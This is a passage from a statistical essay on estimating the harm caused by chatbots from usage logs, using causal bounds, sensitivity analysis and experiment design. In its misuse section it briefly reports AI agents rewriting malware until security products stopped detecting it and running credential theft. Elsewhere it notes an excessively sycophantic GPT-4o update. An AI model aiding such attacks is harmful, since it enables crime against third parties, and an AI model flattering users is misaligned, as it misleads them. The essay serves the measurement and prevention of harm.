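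Although 2% of users have a bad outcome, the number of extra cases ranges from 20 to 50, depending on the comparison. The chatbot could even have helped. If 3% of these people would have fallen ill without a chatbot, it would have prevented 100 cases.

A company choosing between two models needs to compare the output with a different output, and one considering blocking the subject needs to compare it with a refusal. A health ministry that wants to know whether chatbots are bad for the public needs to compare use of the system with no access to it. That comparison is the hardest to make because no usage log covers people without the system.

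### Excess risk and the probability of causation

Let $M=1$ mean that a person received the answer in question and $M=0$ that they received the alternative. Write $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ for what would happen to that person in each case. The excess risk is

$$P(Y_1=1)-P(Y_0=1).$$

If the alternative is the careful answer, the excess risk is 2% − 1.5%, or 0.5 percentage points. A randomized experiment can measure it because it is the difference between two interventional rates.

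It is also a net figure. The frank answer might have made 50 people ill and protected nobody. It might equally have made 200 people ill and protected a different 150, perhaps by warning them off the diet. A court deciding whether the answer injured a particular person would want to know which. The relevant quantity is the probability of causation, also called the probability of necessity. It is the share of harmed recipients who would have been fine with the alternative:

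$$\text{PN}=P(Y_0=0\mid M=1,\,Y=1).$$

Nobody can observe both outcomes for one person, so data usually give only a range. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived the narrowest ranges that different kinds of data allow. If chance decided who received which answer,

$$\max\left\{0,\;1-\frac1{\text{RR}}\right\}\le\text{PN}\le\min\left\{1,\;\frac{P(Y=0\mid M=0)}{P(Y=1\mid M=1)}\right\},$$

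where RR, the relative risk, is $P(Y=1\mid M=1)/P(Y=1\mid M=0)$. In the example RR is 200/150, so the probability of causation lies between 25% and 100%. The two ends correspond to the two stories above, with 50 or all 200 of the ill people owing their illness to the answer. If we can assume that the frank answer never protects anyone, the probability is exactly 25%.

When RR is above 2, the lower bound is above 50%, so some American courts have required evidence that a product at least doubled the risk. But causation can still be probable when RR is lower. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (Zhang, Wang and Miao, 2025) gives an example in which a treatment raises the risk from 10% to 40% in one half of the population and lowers it from 80% to 10% in the other half. The average risk falls from 45% to 25%, yet the treatment caused at least 60% of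 the bad outcomes among the people who received it. *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026) cites a result that splitting people into groups raises the lower bound only if the treatment increases the risk in some groups and reduces it in others. A chatbot could have such opposite effects if it comforts most lonely users but leaves a few much worse off.

Users who choose for themselves may differ from everyone else, and then the simple bounds no longer apply. Tian and Pearl's general bounds combine the users' own choices with an experiment:

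$$\max\left\{0,\frac{P(Y=1)-P(Y_0=1)}{P(M=1,Y=1)}\right\}\le\text{PN}\le\min\left\{1,\frac{P(Y_0=0)-P(M=0,Y=0)}{P(M=1,Y=1)}\right\}.$$

The experiment supplies the two terms with $Y_0$, and records of what people chose and what then happened to them supply the rest. In an invented case, a drug company is sued over a death. Its experiment found 16 deaths per 1,000 patients with the drug and 14 without, which on its own suggests a probability of causation of at least 12.5%. Among patients who chose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users of the drug died and 28 of 1,000 non-users. Overall, 1.5% of these patients died, so the lower bound is

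$$\frac{0.015-0.014}{0.001}=1,$$

and the drug caused every death among the people who chose it. The 28 deaths among non-users already make up 1.4% of all 2,000 patients. According to the experiment, that is the full number who would have died if nobody had taken the drug, so none of those deaths could have been among the users.

The bounds are sometimes too wide to be useful. In the earlier example where 7,000 people get the same answer from either model, choosing model B would seem, from the log alone, to have caused at least 87.5% of the damage among its users. The true figure is zero, and the combined bounds run from 0% to 100%.

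### What OpenAI's suicide figures count

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users that December (figures collected in Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*). At the same rate, almost 1.3 million people would have had such conversations each week.

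The weekly figures count people who wrote something worrying to ChatGPT, regardless of what it replied or what they did next. They include people who were already suicidal when they opened the app and people whom a reply persuaded to call a helpline. The figures also can't simply be added up over a year, because someone in lasting distress may be counted in many different weeks.

Some of the 0.15% will be false alarms, which OpenAI says it has to tolerate to find a useful share of the real cases. If its system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, false alarms would make up a third of the figure.

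To turn the 0.15% into an excess risk, we would need to know what share of the same people would have been planning suicide without ChatGPT. If that share were 0.14%, ChatGPT would account for about 85,000 extra people a week. If it were 0.16%, ChatGPT would be keeping about 85,000 people a week from reaching that point. OpenAI's log is consistent with both. A survey of the general population would not provide the missing figure, because ChatGPT's users are not a random sample of that population and people may tell a chatbot things they would not tell an interviewer.

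### Heavier use and worse outcomes

Randomized experiments can provide the missing comparison, at least for milder harms. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to one of nine conditions for four weeks. The conditions combined three ways of using a chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three types of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages and answered questionnaires about loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

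The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes, but participants who chose to use the chatbot more ended up worse on all four, whatever their condition.

The March 2025 version of the paper had reported several effects of the conditions. For instance, text led to worse outcomes than voice among people who spent the same time with the chatbot. But voice made people spend more time, so this comparison conditions on something the treatment affects and is no longer protected by randomization. Other effects appeared only in particular groups. Among people who began the study highly dependent on chatbots, those with the engaging voice finished less dependent than those with text, but the coefficient was −0.13 on a scale from 1 to 5, which is small even if the effect is real.

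Heavy use may be linked to worse outcomes because hours with a chatbot displace friends and deepen loneliness, or because people whose lives are getting worse turn to the chatbot more. Both could be true of the same person. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which weakens the second explanation but doesn't rule it out. If someone's relationship ends in the second week, both their loneliness and their chatbot use may rise, and the first questionnaire can't have captured that. The researchers can't separate the two explanations because they assigned the type of chatbot, not the amount of use. A company's log has the same problem, and it lacks a starting measure of loneliness to adjust for.

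The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using a chatbot helps or harms compared with not using one. A smaller experiment did include such groups. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a study of 296 first-semester students. Each did one of three things every day for two weeks: text another student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write a one-sentence journal entry. Only those who texted a person became less lonely. The chatbot did no better than the journal, but for a student who would otherwise have texted somebody, it could well mean more loneliness. 404 Media reports that the same laboratory also followed more than 2,000 people for a year and found that higher chatbot use went with more loneliness. Nobody assigned those people their level of use, so chatbots may have made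 them lonelier, or lonelier people may have used chatbots more.

We can't learn much about severe harm from these results. At OpenAI's rate, one or two of the 981 participants would show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, far too few to compare nine conditions. The average effect could also be near zero even if the chatbot made a small group of participants much worse.

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that a support group had collected from people who linked a mental health problem to a chatbot, or from their families and friends. Clinicians found descriptions of delusions in 102 of the reports, and four described a suicide. Most of the harms with a reported start date began in the second or third quarter of 2025. That April, an update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, and ChatGPT began to draw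 on earlier chats. A sudden change in the model would help to isolate its effect if the users stayed the same, but use was also growing. Morrin and colleagues say that their self-selected reports provide no evidence of causality.

### Misuse and uplift

Deliberate misuse usually harms people who never used the system. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes criminals who broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The usage log of such an attack contains the attacker's exchanges with the system, but the customers' losses are recorded elsewhere, if at all. One harmful conversation of this kind may also do more damage than thousands of others.

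Anthropic tries to assess uplift, its term for how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they would have without it. Its investigators look at speed, scale and depth. In one case, the attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A Russian espionage group had agents that kept rewriting its malware until security products stopped detecting it.

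These facts describe what happened with AI. To estimate what would have happened without it, Anthropic relies on its investigators' judgement, for example that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators just a year earlier. The investigators study attackers for a living and are probably right that the difference is large. But they have no control group, and a comparison with the past includes the effects of everything else that has changed. Anthropic also picked its cases for being notable, so their average uplift is likely to be higher than that of ordinary misuse.

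Anthropic's definition compares having AI with having no AI, but an attacker whom Claude refuses can often use another model. Suppose 1,000 people attempt a fraud using one company's model.

| Situation | Frauds that succeed | Extra frauds due to the company's model |
|---|---|---|
| The model helps | 600 | |
| The model refuses, and people turn to other models | 500 | 100 (17%) |
| People have only search engines and ordinary software | 200 | 400 (67%) |

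The company's own contribution is 100 frauds, while AI as a whole contributes 400. The company's contribution shrinks as substitutes improve. If several companies offer equally helpful models, each can correctly say that its own refusal would have prevented very little, although together they account for two thirds of the frauds. A low causal share is therefore a weak excuse for one company when its competitors can make the same argument, but it is still the right number for predicting what would happen if that company alone tightened its safeguards. Even that prediction may overstate the benefit of refusing, because a provider can disrupt an attack it detects, and nobody does so when an attacker runs an open-weight model privately.

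### Counting incidents

Since logs are private and contain little information about consequences, some researchers start from public reports of harm. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how many conversations a year in the United States involve a chatbot encouraging, or failing to discourage, suicide or self-harm. They used a language model to search the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports, for matching cases. The search found two entries for 2024, with one conversation each, and 12 for 2025, with an estimated total of between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations.

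Two of the 12 entries produced almost the whole total, so the jump has little to do with chatbots becoming more dangerous. Both were general articles. One reported OpenAI's statement about the number of users with signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other reported an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. Of the other ten entries, six described individual cases, three described safety tests, and one was another general article. After the researchers removed general articles and duplicates from a similar OECD database, one case remained in 2024 and three in 2025, which they counted as four instances of harm.

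Mengesha and colleagues treat database counts as a lower limit on the true number. That is reasonable for the individual cases, but the figure of 10,014 comes partly from counting distressed users rather than bad replies.

They also made a separate estimate from usage figures. They put weekly chatbot users in the United States at about 243 million by December 2025 and applied OpenAI's 0.15%, which gives about 365,000 relevant conversations a week. They estimated about 12 million such conversations for all of 2025, up from 4 million in 2024. They then multiplied by the share of replies that fell short of OpenAI's standard, which they assumed was 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% afterwards. This gave 2.4 million bad replies in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, or one for every three relevant conversations that year.

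The estimate's weak point is the share of bad replies, which comes from tests that OpenAI built out of conversations its models were likely to get wrong. OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests do not represent normal traffic. If 1% of real replies had fallen short in 2025, there would have been 120,000 bad replies. The standard for a bad reply is also uncertain, since OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another about such replies only 71% to 77% of the time.

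The trend is more reliable than the total, because a constant error cancels out when years are compared. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that the total rose while the number of bad replies per relevant conversation fell by almost half, but they give this pattern a probability of only 59%. All of these numbers, from four to four million, are counts of events in which a chatbot did badly, not estimates of how many people would have avoided harm if it had replied differently.

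### Linking logs to outcomes

The direct solution is to find out what happened to the users. Fang and colleagues could link participants' messages to their questionnaires because the participants had joined a study. A company could survey a sample of its users some weeks after a conversation, or match accounts with hospital and death records.

Comparing rates of rare harms takes very large samples. To reliably detect a difference between 0.14% and 0.15%, researchers would need outcomes for about 2.3 million people in each of two groups, even if people were assigned to the groups at random. Matching chats to health records for that many people would attach names and medical histories to some of the most private text people write. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a small group that reviews disturbing ChatGPT messages, and one person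 who did this work felt as if she were reading people's diaries. If users knew that their chats might be linked to their health records, some would stop confiding in the chatbot, including people with nobody else to tell.

An outside body could do the matching and return only totals. It could also ask for consent first, but the people who agree may differ from those who refuse in ways that bias the estimate. Matching is rarely possible for misuse, because the victims are unknown until somebody investigates the crime.

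### Harmful output as a surrogate

In practice, companies measure harmful output and hope that the harm caused rises and falls with it. Medical researchers call such a substitute measure a surrogate outcome, and they have learned to be careful with surrogates. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign, until a large trial found that some of these drugs increased deaths.

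The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the standard condition in 1989. Write $G=1$ if a grader judges an answer harmful and $G=0$ if not, and suppose that chance decides which model $A$ each person gets. Harmful output is a valid surrogate for damage $Y$ if it predicts damage and

$$P(Y=1\mid G,A)=P(Y=1\mid G).$$

In words, once we know the verdict on the answer, knowing which model wrote it tells us nothing more about the chance of damage. If damage then follows a share $h_1$ of harmful answers and $h_0$ of harmless ones, and the models' rates of harmful output are $g_A$ and $g_B$, the difference in damage between them is

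$$(g_B-g_A)(h_1-h_0).$$

A company could measure $h_1$ and $h_0$ once, in a study with real outcomes, and afterwards only count harmful outputs.

The condition fails if one model's harmful answers are more useful to criminals. Suppose model A gives 25 harmful answers per 100,000 and 2% of them lead to damage, while model B gives half as many but 6% of them lead to damage. Replacing A with B would halve the rate of harmful answers but raise the rate of answers that lead to damage from 0.5 to 0.75 per 100,000. A grader that scores how much an answer would help a criminal, instead of just whether it breaks a rule, would detect some of this difference.

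Counting harmful outputs can also overstate how much harm a stricter model prevents. A grader counts a refusal as harmless, but a refused fraudster may get the same help elsewhere. If so, damage is more common after a strict model's "harmless" answers than after a permissive model's, because more of the strict model's answers are refusals to people who mean harm.

The surrogate can also miss harm that no single answer causes. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, but after many sessions the person may find it harder to consider any other explanation. This is an illustration, and they do not claim that it happens often. If it does, two models could have identical rates of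 harmful output and very different effects on their users. Grading whole histories instead of single answers might reveal the pattern, but a company would still need data on users' outcomes to learn whether it causes harm.

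## Bounds and experiments when the log is not enough

When a log does not determine a harm rate, an analyst can still calculate a range that must contain it. Economists call this partial identification. The width of the range depends on what the analyst assumes, so it helps to begin by assuming nothing about the missing data.

### Bounds that assume nothing

The economist Charles Manski applied this approach to treatment effects in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (1990). *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) retells one of his early examples. Researchers interview a sample of homeless people and want to know how many have a home six months later, but can find only some of them by then. Among the people they can't find, the share with a home could be anything from 0% to 100%.

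A log with missing conversations has the same structure. If the log covers a share $c$ of the traffic and its harm rate is $\theta_{\text{log}}$, the overall rate $\theta$ satisfies

$$c\,\theta_{\text{log}}\;\le\;\theta\;\le\;c\,\theta_{\text{log}}+(1-c).$$

With 80% coverage and a logged rate of 25 per 100,000, the overall rate lies between 20 and 20,020 per 100,000. Molinari stresses that only a different kind of data, such as a log with fewer gaps, narrows a range like this.

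The upper limit would require every unlogged conversation to be harmful, which is implausible. If the company assumes that the unlogged rate is within a factor of five of the logged rate, the unlogged rate lies between 5 and 125, and the overall rate between 21 and 45. The factor of five is a judgement and can easily be too small. In the earlier example where people who intended harm avoided the log, the rate on sensitive subjects was 40 per 100,000 in the log and 190 outside it, a ratio of 4.75, just under the limit of five. Molinari recommends starting from the data alone, then adding assumptions in steps and reporting how much each one narrows the range.

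The same bounds apply when users choose their own model. In the running example, model B handles 20.6% of a million conversations and produces about 170 harmful outputs. If we assume nothing about the other 79.4%, the harm rate with every conversation assigned to B is between 17 and 79,417 per 100,000. For model A, the range is 16 to 20,616. Bounds of this kind can never show which of two models is safer, because the range for the difference between their harm rates always includes zero.

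### Limiting how far hidden factors shift the choice

A more useful range requires some limit on self-selection. The statistician Zhiqiang Tan proposed one in 2006, now known as the marginal sensitivity model. Let $e(x)$ be the share of people sending context $x$ who choose model B, and $e(x,u)$ the same share among those with hidden state $u$. The model assumes that

$$\frac1\Gamma\;\le\;\frac{e(x,u)/(1-e(x,u))}{e(x)/(1-e(x))}\;\le\;\Gamma.$$

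In words, knowing the hidden state would change the odds of choosing model B by at most a factor of $\Gamma$. If $\Gamma=1$, the context accounts for all the confounding. If 20.6% of people choose model B and $\Gamma=2$, the share choosing it in any hidden group must be between 11% and 34%. In *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*, Dorn and Guo (2021) point out that the analyst doesn't have to specify what the hidden factors are, how many there are or how they influence the choice.

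Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, turn this into limits on weights. If $W=1/e(x)$ is the weight the analyst would normally give a record, the correct weight $W^*$ lies between

$$1+\frac{W-1}{\Gamma}\quad\text{and}\quad 1+\Gamma\,(W-1).$$

Suppose the company knows which model handled each conversation and whether the output was harmful, but knows nothing about the contexts. Then $W=1/0.206=4.85$ for every record from model B. With $\Gamma=2$, each harmful output stands for between 2.93 and 8.71 harmful outputs among all users, so model B's rate under assignment is between 50 and 148 per 100,000. The true rate, 24.95, is below this interval.

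| $\Gamma$ | Model B's rate under assignment, per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82.5 |
| 1.5 | 61 to 115 |
| 2 | 50 to 148 |
| 4 | 33 to 279 |
| 8.2 | 25 to 554 |
| 15.4 | 21 to 1,026 |
| No limit | 17 to 79,417 |

The interval first includes the true rate when $\Gamma$ is about 8.2. The actual confounding is stronger, with a $\Gamma$ of 15.4, because ill-intentioned users choose model B 80% of the time (odds of 4), while the odds for users as a whole are 0.26. The interval includes the true rate at a smaller $\Gamma$ because its lower end is calculated as if every harmful output came from the users most likely to choose model B, but about 10 of the 170 came from ordinary users.

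These calculations also use the fact that the correct weights must average 4.85, because model B's records together have to represent exactly one million conversations. A 2019 method by Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya does not impose this average. It divides by the sum of the weights and lets that sum vary, which gives an interval of 28 to 245 for $\Gamma=2$. The upper end of 245 would require a harmful output to stand for more than 14 others, but the assumption allows at most 8.71. Dorn and Guo show that such intervals are nearly always wider than necessary.

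If the log includes the contexts, a similar constraint applies to each kind of request. For example, if half of the people who ask about chemistry choose model B, the correct weights for chemistry questions must average 2. Dorn and Guo prove that a single constraint captures everything the data imply about the average outcome. But their statistical guarantees for estimates from a finite sample require a continuous outcome, and a verdict of harmful or harmless is binary.

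### Choosing Γ when intent drives the choice

No log contains the value of $\Gamma$. *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2024) calls its version of the parameter an assumption that researchers cannot estimate from data. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) describes the choice of a value as "an important yet unresolved issue".

Many researchers report the smallest value of $\Gamma$ that would overturn their conclusion instead of choosing one value. In the raw log of the running example, model B looks four times as harmful as model A, and the intervals for the two models begin to overlap when $\Gamma$ reaches about 4.1. Model B is actually the safer model, and the raw comparison is wrong because the true $\Gamma$ is 15.4. A threshold of 4.1 might still reassure a reader used to medical studies. *Doubly valid and doubly sharp sensitivity analysis to unobserved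 confounding* (2026) reports results for values between 1.08 and 1.5 in two sets of patient data, and a conclusion that survived a value of 4 would look very solid there.

Strong self-selection is quite plausible among chatbot users. In Sam Altman's figures for ChatGPT's old model menu, the odds of choosing a reasoning model were more than seven times as high for Plus subscribers as for free users, and subscription is only one of the characteristics that could affect the choice. Someone who needs a capable model to commit a crime may have more reason than a subscriber to choose carefully.

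A common way to judge $\Gamma$ is to treat a recorded variable as if it were hidden and measure how much it shifts the odds. *Doubly valid and doubly sharp sensitivity analysis to unobserved confounding* did this for a study in which a heart procedure seemed to reduce patients' survival. Most of the recorded variables shifted the odds by more than was needed to explain away the result, so the researchers did not accept that the procedure was harmful.

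McClean, Branson and Kennedy (2024), in *Calibrated sensitivity models*, explain how this comparison can mislead. If several variables carry similar information, leaving out one changes little because the others make up for it. In a usage log, account age, past refusals and the subject of the request might all reflect intent, so each would look unimportant by itself. Leaving out the whole group would better show its influence. They also warn that analysts can choose the comparison variables to make their results look robust. They propose assuming that hidden confounding is at most a stated multiple of the measured confounding, which makes the choice of variables explicit and lets the analyst include the uncertainty in measuring that confounding.

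Some methods limit confounding on average instead of for every individual. Kallus and Zhou suggest a "budget" for cases where hidden factors matter only for a few exceptional people, and *Kernel Conditional Moment Constraints for Confounding Robust Inference* (2023) extends Tan's model with general measures of the distance between distributions. A budget hardly helps when harm is rare, even though ill-intentioned users are exceptional people. Harmful outputs make up 0.08% of model B's conversations, so giving all of them the most extreme weight barely changes the average that the budget limits. A budget large enough to allow for the real confounding therefore leaves the interval as wide as before.

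Experiments provide better evidence about $\Gamma$. *Hidden yet quantifiable* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2023) compares the result of a randomized trial with the range that observational data allow at each value of $\Gamma$. If the result lies outside the range for some value, the confounding must be stronger than that value allows. In the running example, a large enough experiment would put model B's rate near 25, and the company would learn that $\Gamma$ is at least 8.2. This is only a lower limit, but De Bartolomeis and colleagues point out that a value calibrated from observational data alone can differ from the truth by any amount. Their method assumes that the treatment effect for people with the same recorded features is the same in the trial and in the observational data.

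### Assigning models at random

Kallus and Zhou mention eBay's search advertisements as a case where users' hidden intent biased the results. Observational studies suggested that the advertisements worked, but did not account for what users already intended to do. A randomized trial showed that the apparent benefit was spurious.

To compare two models at random, a company needs enough conversations for rare harms to appear. The usual formula for the number in each group is

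$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[\theta_A(1-\theta_A)+\theta_B(1-\theta_B)\big]}{(\theta_A-\theta_B)^2},$$

which gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. For rates of 50 and 25 per 100,000, $n$ is about 94,000. The company would expect about 47 harmful outputs in one group and 24 in the other.

That calculation treats conversations as independent. The company should normally assign users, not conversations, because someone who gets a refusal from one model could otherwise open a new chat and try the other. If each user has $m$ conversations and the outcomes of one user's conversations have correlation $r$, the required number of conversations grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)r$. With ten conversations per user and a correlation of 0.05, it rises to about 137,000 per group. Clustering as strong as in Kireyev's GPT-3.5 Turbo data would raise it to four million.

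The experiment needs far fewer conversations if it concentrates on those where harm is more likely. Among ill-intentioned users, the models' harm rates are 4% and 2%, and about 1,100 conversations per group would be enough to detect the difference. The company can't recognize these users, but it can include risky kinds of request in the experiment more often and weight the results accordingly.

For harmful output in single answers, replay usually takes fewer resources than an experiment and doesn't disrupt users. An experiment is more useful for measuring caused harm and for conversations in which users react to the answers. But it can't measure the full harm rate after release, because it includes only people who already use the product and misses those who would join because model B is good at fraud.

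### Recording the choice before overriding it

A company can learn more from an experiment if it records which model each user picked before assigning one. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl show why in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, using an invented casino with two slot machines that sense whether a player is drunk. Drunk players prefer the machine with blinking lights, sober players prefer the other, and the casino sets each machine to pay less to the people who would naturally choose it. Players who follow their inclination win 15% of the time on either machine. An inspector who assigns players to machines at random finds that they win 30% of the time on both, which is the legal minimum.

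The two machines look equally good by either figure. But a player's inclination is evidence about the hidden factors. According to the casino's payout table, players who go against their inclination win 45% of the time. To discover this experimentally, researchers have to stop people just before they play, note which machine they were about to use, and randomize within each group. Bareinboim and colleagues call this intention-specific randomization.

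A chatbot user's choice of model can indicate intent in the same way. In the earlier example of 7,000 people who send one question, consider the version where only model B answers it. The log doesn't show what model A's 6,000 users would do with the answer, so model B's harm rate if all 7,000 people were assigned to it could be anywhere from 0.6% to 86%. If the company gives model B to a random 600 of the people who picked model A, on average three of them will do damage, a rate of 0.5%. Even with so few cases, the 95% interval for model B's overall rate shrinks to about 0.7% to 1.8%.

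Most users can keep the model they chose. Their data show what happens when people follow their own choice, so the company needs to override only enough choices to learn about the alternative. Recording each user's choice also helps with decisions that affect only some users. For example, a company that plans to retire model A needs to know how model A's users would behave with model B, which may differ considerably from the average over all users.

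This design works only if the recorded choices reflect users' actual preferences. Users who know that the company may override them could pick at random, or keep opening accounts until they get the model they want. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) notes that the information Bareinboim and colleagues need may be unavailable in practice, and proposes using people's compliance with their assignments as partial evidence of their hidden type. A company could similarly record who switches back to model B after being moved to model A.

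### Default switches and staggered rollouts

Sometimes a company doesn't want to force a model on anyone, but can change which one appears first. If it switches the default for a random half of its users, the default becomes an instrument: something that affects which model people use and has no other connection with harm. Let $Z$ be 1 for users whose default is model B and 0 for the rest, and let $A_B$ be 1 if model B handles the conversation and 0 otherwise. The effect of model B among people who follow the default is

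$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[Y\mid Z=1]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid Z=0]}{\mathbb{E}[A_B\mid Z=1]-\mathbb{E}[A_B\mid Z=0]},$$

provided that nobody does the opposite of what the default suggests.

Suppose that switching the default raises ordinary users' use of model B from 20% to 80%, while ill-intentioned users choose it 80% of the time either way. With the harm rates of the running example:

| | Default is model A | Default is model B |
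|---|---|---|
| Share of conversations with model B | 20.6% | 80% |
| Harmful outputs per 100,000 | 32.9 | 29.9 |

The formula gives $-2.97/0.594=-5$ per 100,000. This is correct for ordinary users, whose rate falls from 10 to 5. But giving everyone model B instead of model A would reduce the rate by 25, and most of that reduction would come from ill-intentioned users, whom the default does not affect.

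The error can also lead a company that relies on default switches to conclude that the more dangerous model is safer. If model B gave harmful answers to 8% of ill-intentioned users instead of 2%, the formula would still give −5, although moving everybody from model A to model B would raise the harm rate by 35 per 100,000.

When a treatment affects people differently, an instrument does not determine the average effect in the population. *Going Beyond LATE* (2015), a study of an American job training programme for disadvantaged young people, deals with this limitation by calculating bounds on the average effect. Without further assumptions, such bounds are too wide to be of much use for rare harm. In the group whose default is model B, 80% of conversations use that model, so model B's harm rate under assignment is again between 20 and 20,020 per 100,000. The study narrows its bounds by assuming,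 among other things, that some groups have average outcomes at least as high as others. A company could similarly assume that people who insist on model B are at least as likely to cause harm as people who follow the default, but this gives only a lower limit on the rate.

Default switches also require very large samples, because many people don't change models. Detecting the difference between 32.9 and 29.9 would take about 5.6 million conversations per group.

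A staggered rollout uses time or place as the instrument. The company releases model B in randomly chosen countries first and compares them with countries still waiting. If the waiting countries have no access, ill-intentioned users there can't choose model B, and the comparison includes those users. The company can also count the new users that the release attracts, which an experiment on existing accounts would miss. But people in waiting countries can obtain accounts in countries that already have access, and methods for misusing the model spread across borders. If the company chooses the order itself, for example by starting with countries where it expects few problems, the release date is no longer a valid instrument.

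### Proxies for intent

An analyst can also try to correct for intent by using a recorded sign of it. Suppose accounts with an earlier blocked request make up 60% of ill-intentioned conversations and 5% of ordinary ones. Suppose also that, once we know a person's intent, this sign has no further connection with their choice of model or the harm. Of model B's 170 harmful outputs, about 96.5 then come from flagged accounts and 73.4 from others. Writing $h_{\text{ill}}$ and $h_{\text{ord}}$ for the harmful outputs from the two kinds of user, the analyst can solve

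$$0.6\,h_{\text{ill}}+0.05\,h_{\text{ord}}=96.5,\qquad 0.4\,h_{\text{ill}}+0.95\,h_{\text{ord}}=73.4,$$

and get 160 and 9.9. The same calculation on all conversations shows how many users of each kind chose each model. Together these numbers give the correct rate under assignment, 24.95, without identifying a single ill-intentioned person.

The method depends heavily on the 5% rate of false signs. If the analyst assumes 4% instead, the estimate becomes 43 per 100,000. Ill-intentioned users are so rare that a small error in the false-sign rate adds thousands of falsely counted users, just as a small error in a grader's specificity adds harms that never happened.

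An analyst who has two different signs of intent may not need to know their error rates, as in the method of Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit. However, intent must affect the two signs in separate ways, so two signs from the same classifier would not work because they would share its mistakes.

### Correcting a large log with a small experiment

The three-source design of Jin and Syrgkanis is one way to combine a small experiment with a large log. Kallus, Puli and Shalit (2018), in *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding*, developed a more general method for estimating how a treatment's effect varies between people. It has three steps:

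1. Estimate the difference between the treatments from the log for each set of recorded features $x$, ignoring hidden confounding. Call the result $\hat\omega(x)$.
2. In the experiment, measure how far $\hat\omega(x)$ is from the randomized results, and fit a simple function $\hat\eta(x)$ to the gap.
3. Use $\hat\omega(x)+\hat\eta(x)$ as the estimate for everybody, including kinds of people who took no part in the experiment.

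The method extrapolates the bias instead of the effect. Kallus and colleagues argue that this is safer because the bias may follow a simpler pattern than the effect. If the log has no hidden confounding, the correction is close to zero. Their proof assumes that the bias is a linear function of the features or has some other known form. The method did better than standard approaches on data from a large school experiment on small classes and teachers' aides.

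The extrapolation is hard to trust for harm, because a company will probably leave the most dangerous subjects out of its experiment. If intent hardly matters for the remaining requests, the fitted correction will be small, and the method will apply it to questions about poisons or malware, where self-selection may be strongest. The company could instead use the corrected estimate only for subjects the experiment covered and give bounds for the others.

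### Exposing people to a riskier model

An experiment that measures harm allows some of it to happen. The earlier example moved 600 people from a model that refused to one that answered, and we would expect three of them to do damage that the refusal might have prevented. Their victims would not have agreed to take part. Asking users for consent doesn't solve this, and people planning a crime would probably decline.

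Running no experiment can do more harm than running one. Doctors used to prescribe hormone therapy to menopausal women partly to prevent heart disease, because observational studies suggested that it worked. Kallus and Zhou describe how the Women's Health Initiative ran an observational study and a randomized trial in parallel. In the observational study, women who took hormones had 40–50% less coronary heart disease. In the trial, the hormone group had so much more of it that the researchers stopped that part early. Prescriptions later fell by 80%. The trial harmed some participants, but routine prescriptions had exposed far more women to the same risk.

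A similar comparison applies to model releases. If a new model produces 25 more harmful outputs per 100,000 conversations than the old one, an experiment that gives it 94,000 conversations adds about 24 harmful outputs. A full release to a million conversations a month adds 250 every month, and without a comparison group the company may not notice. The case for an experiment is strongest when the company would otherwise release the model to everybody, and much weaker when it could keep the old model or test further without users.

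Several precautions reduce the risk. The company can replay old conversations first and drop any model that does badly. It can randomize only between models it already considers acceptable to release, stop the experiment at a preset number of harmful outputs, and have somebody outside the product team watch the count. For harms such as help with biological weapons, where a single success could be catastrophic, no sample size justifies giving people dangerous answers to see what they do. The company then has to rely on replay and wide bounds, and it won't know the rate of caused harm.

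### What a published harm rate should state

Frauen and colleagues see it as a strength to make the limits of identification explicit, because practitioners can then see when the data can answer a question reliably. Readers need at least six things to judge a published harm rate. The examples in the table are invented.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | Harmful output or caused harm, which of the three harm rates it is, and the sampling error | 25 harmful outputs per 100,000 in current traffic (95% interval 22 to 28) |
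| Denominator | Turns, conversations or users, and the period | Conversations in October |
| Coverage | The share of traffic in the log, what is missing, and the range this implies | 80%, without temporary chats or business customers; 21 to 45 overall if the missing rate is within a factor of five |
| Grader error | Sensitivity and specificity, how people measured them, and whether they differ between models | 0.8 and 0.999, from randomly sampled human labels for each model |
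| Overlap | The effective sample size before clipping, and any subjects where the logging model never gave the relevant answers | No estimate for biology questions, which the old model always refused |
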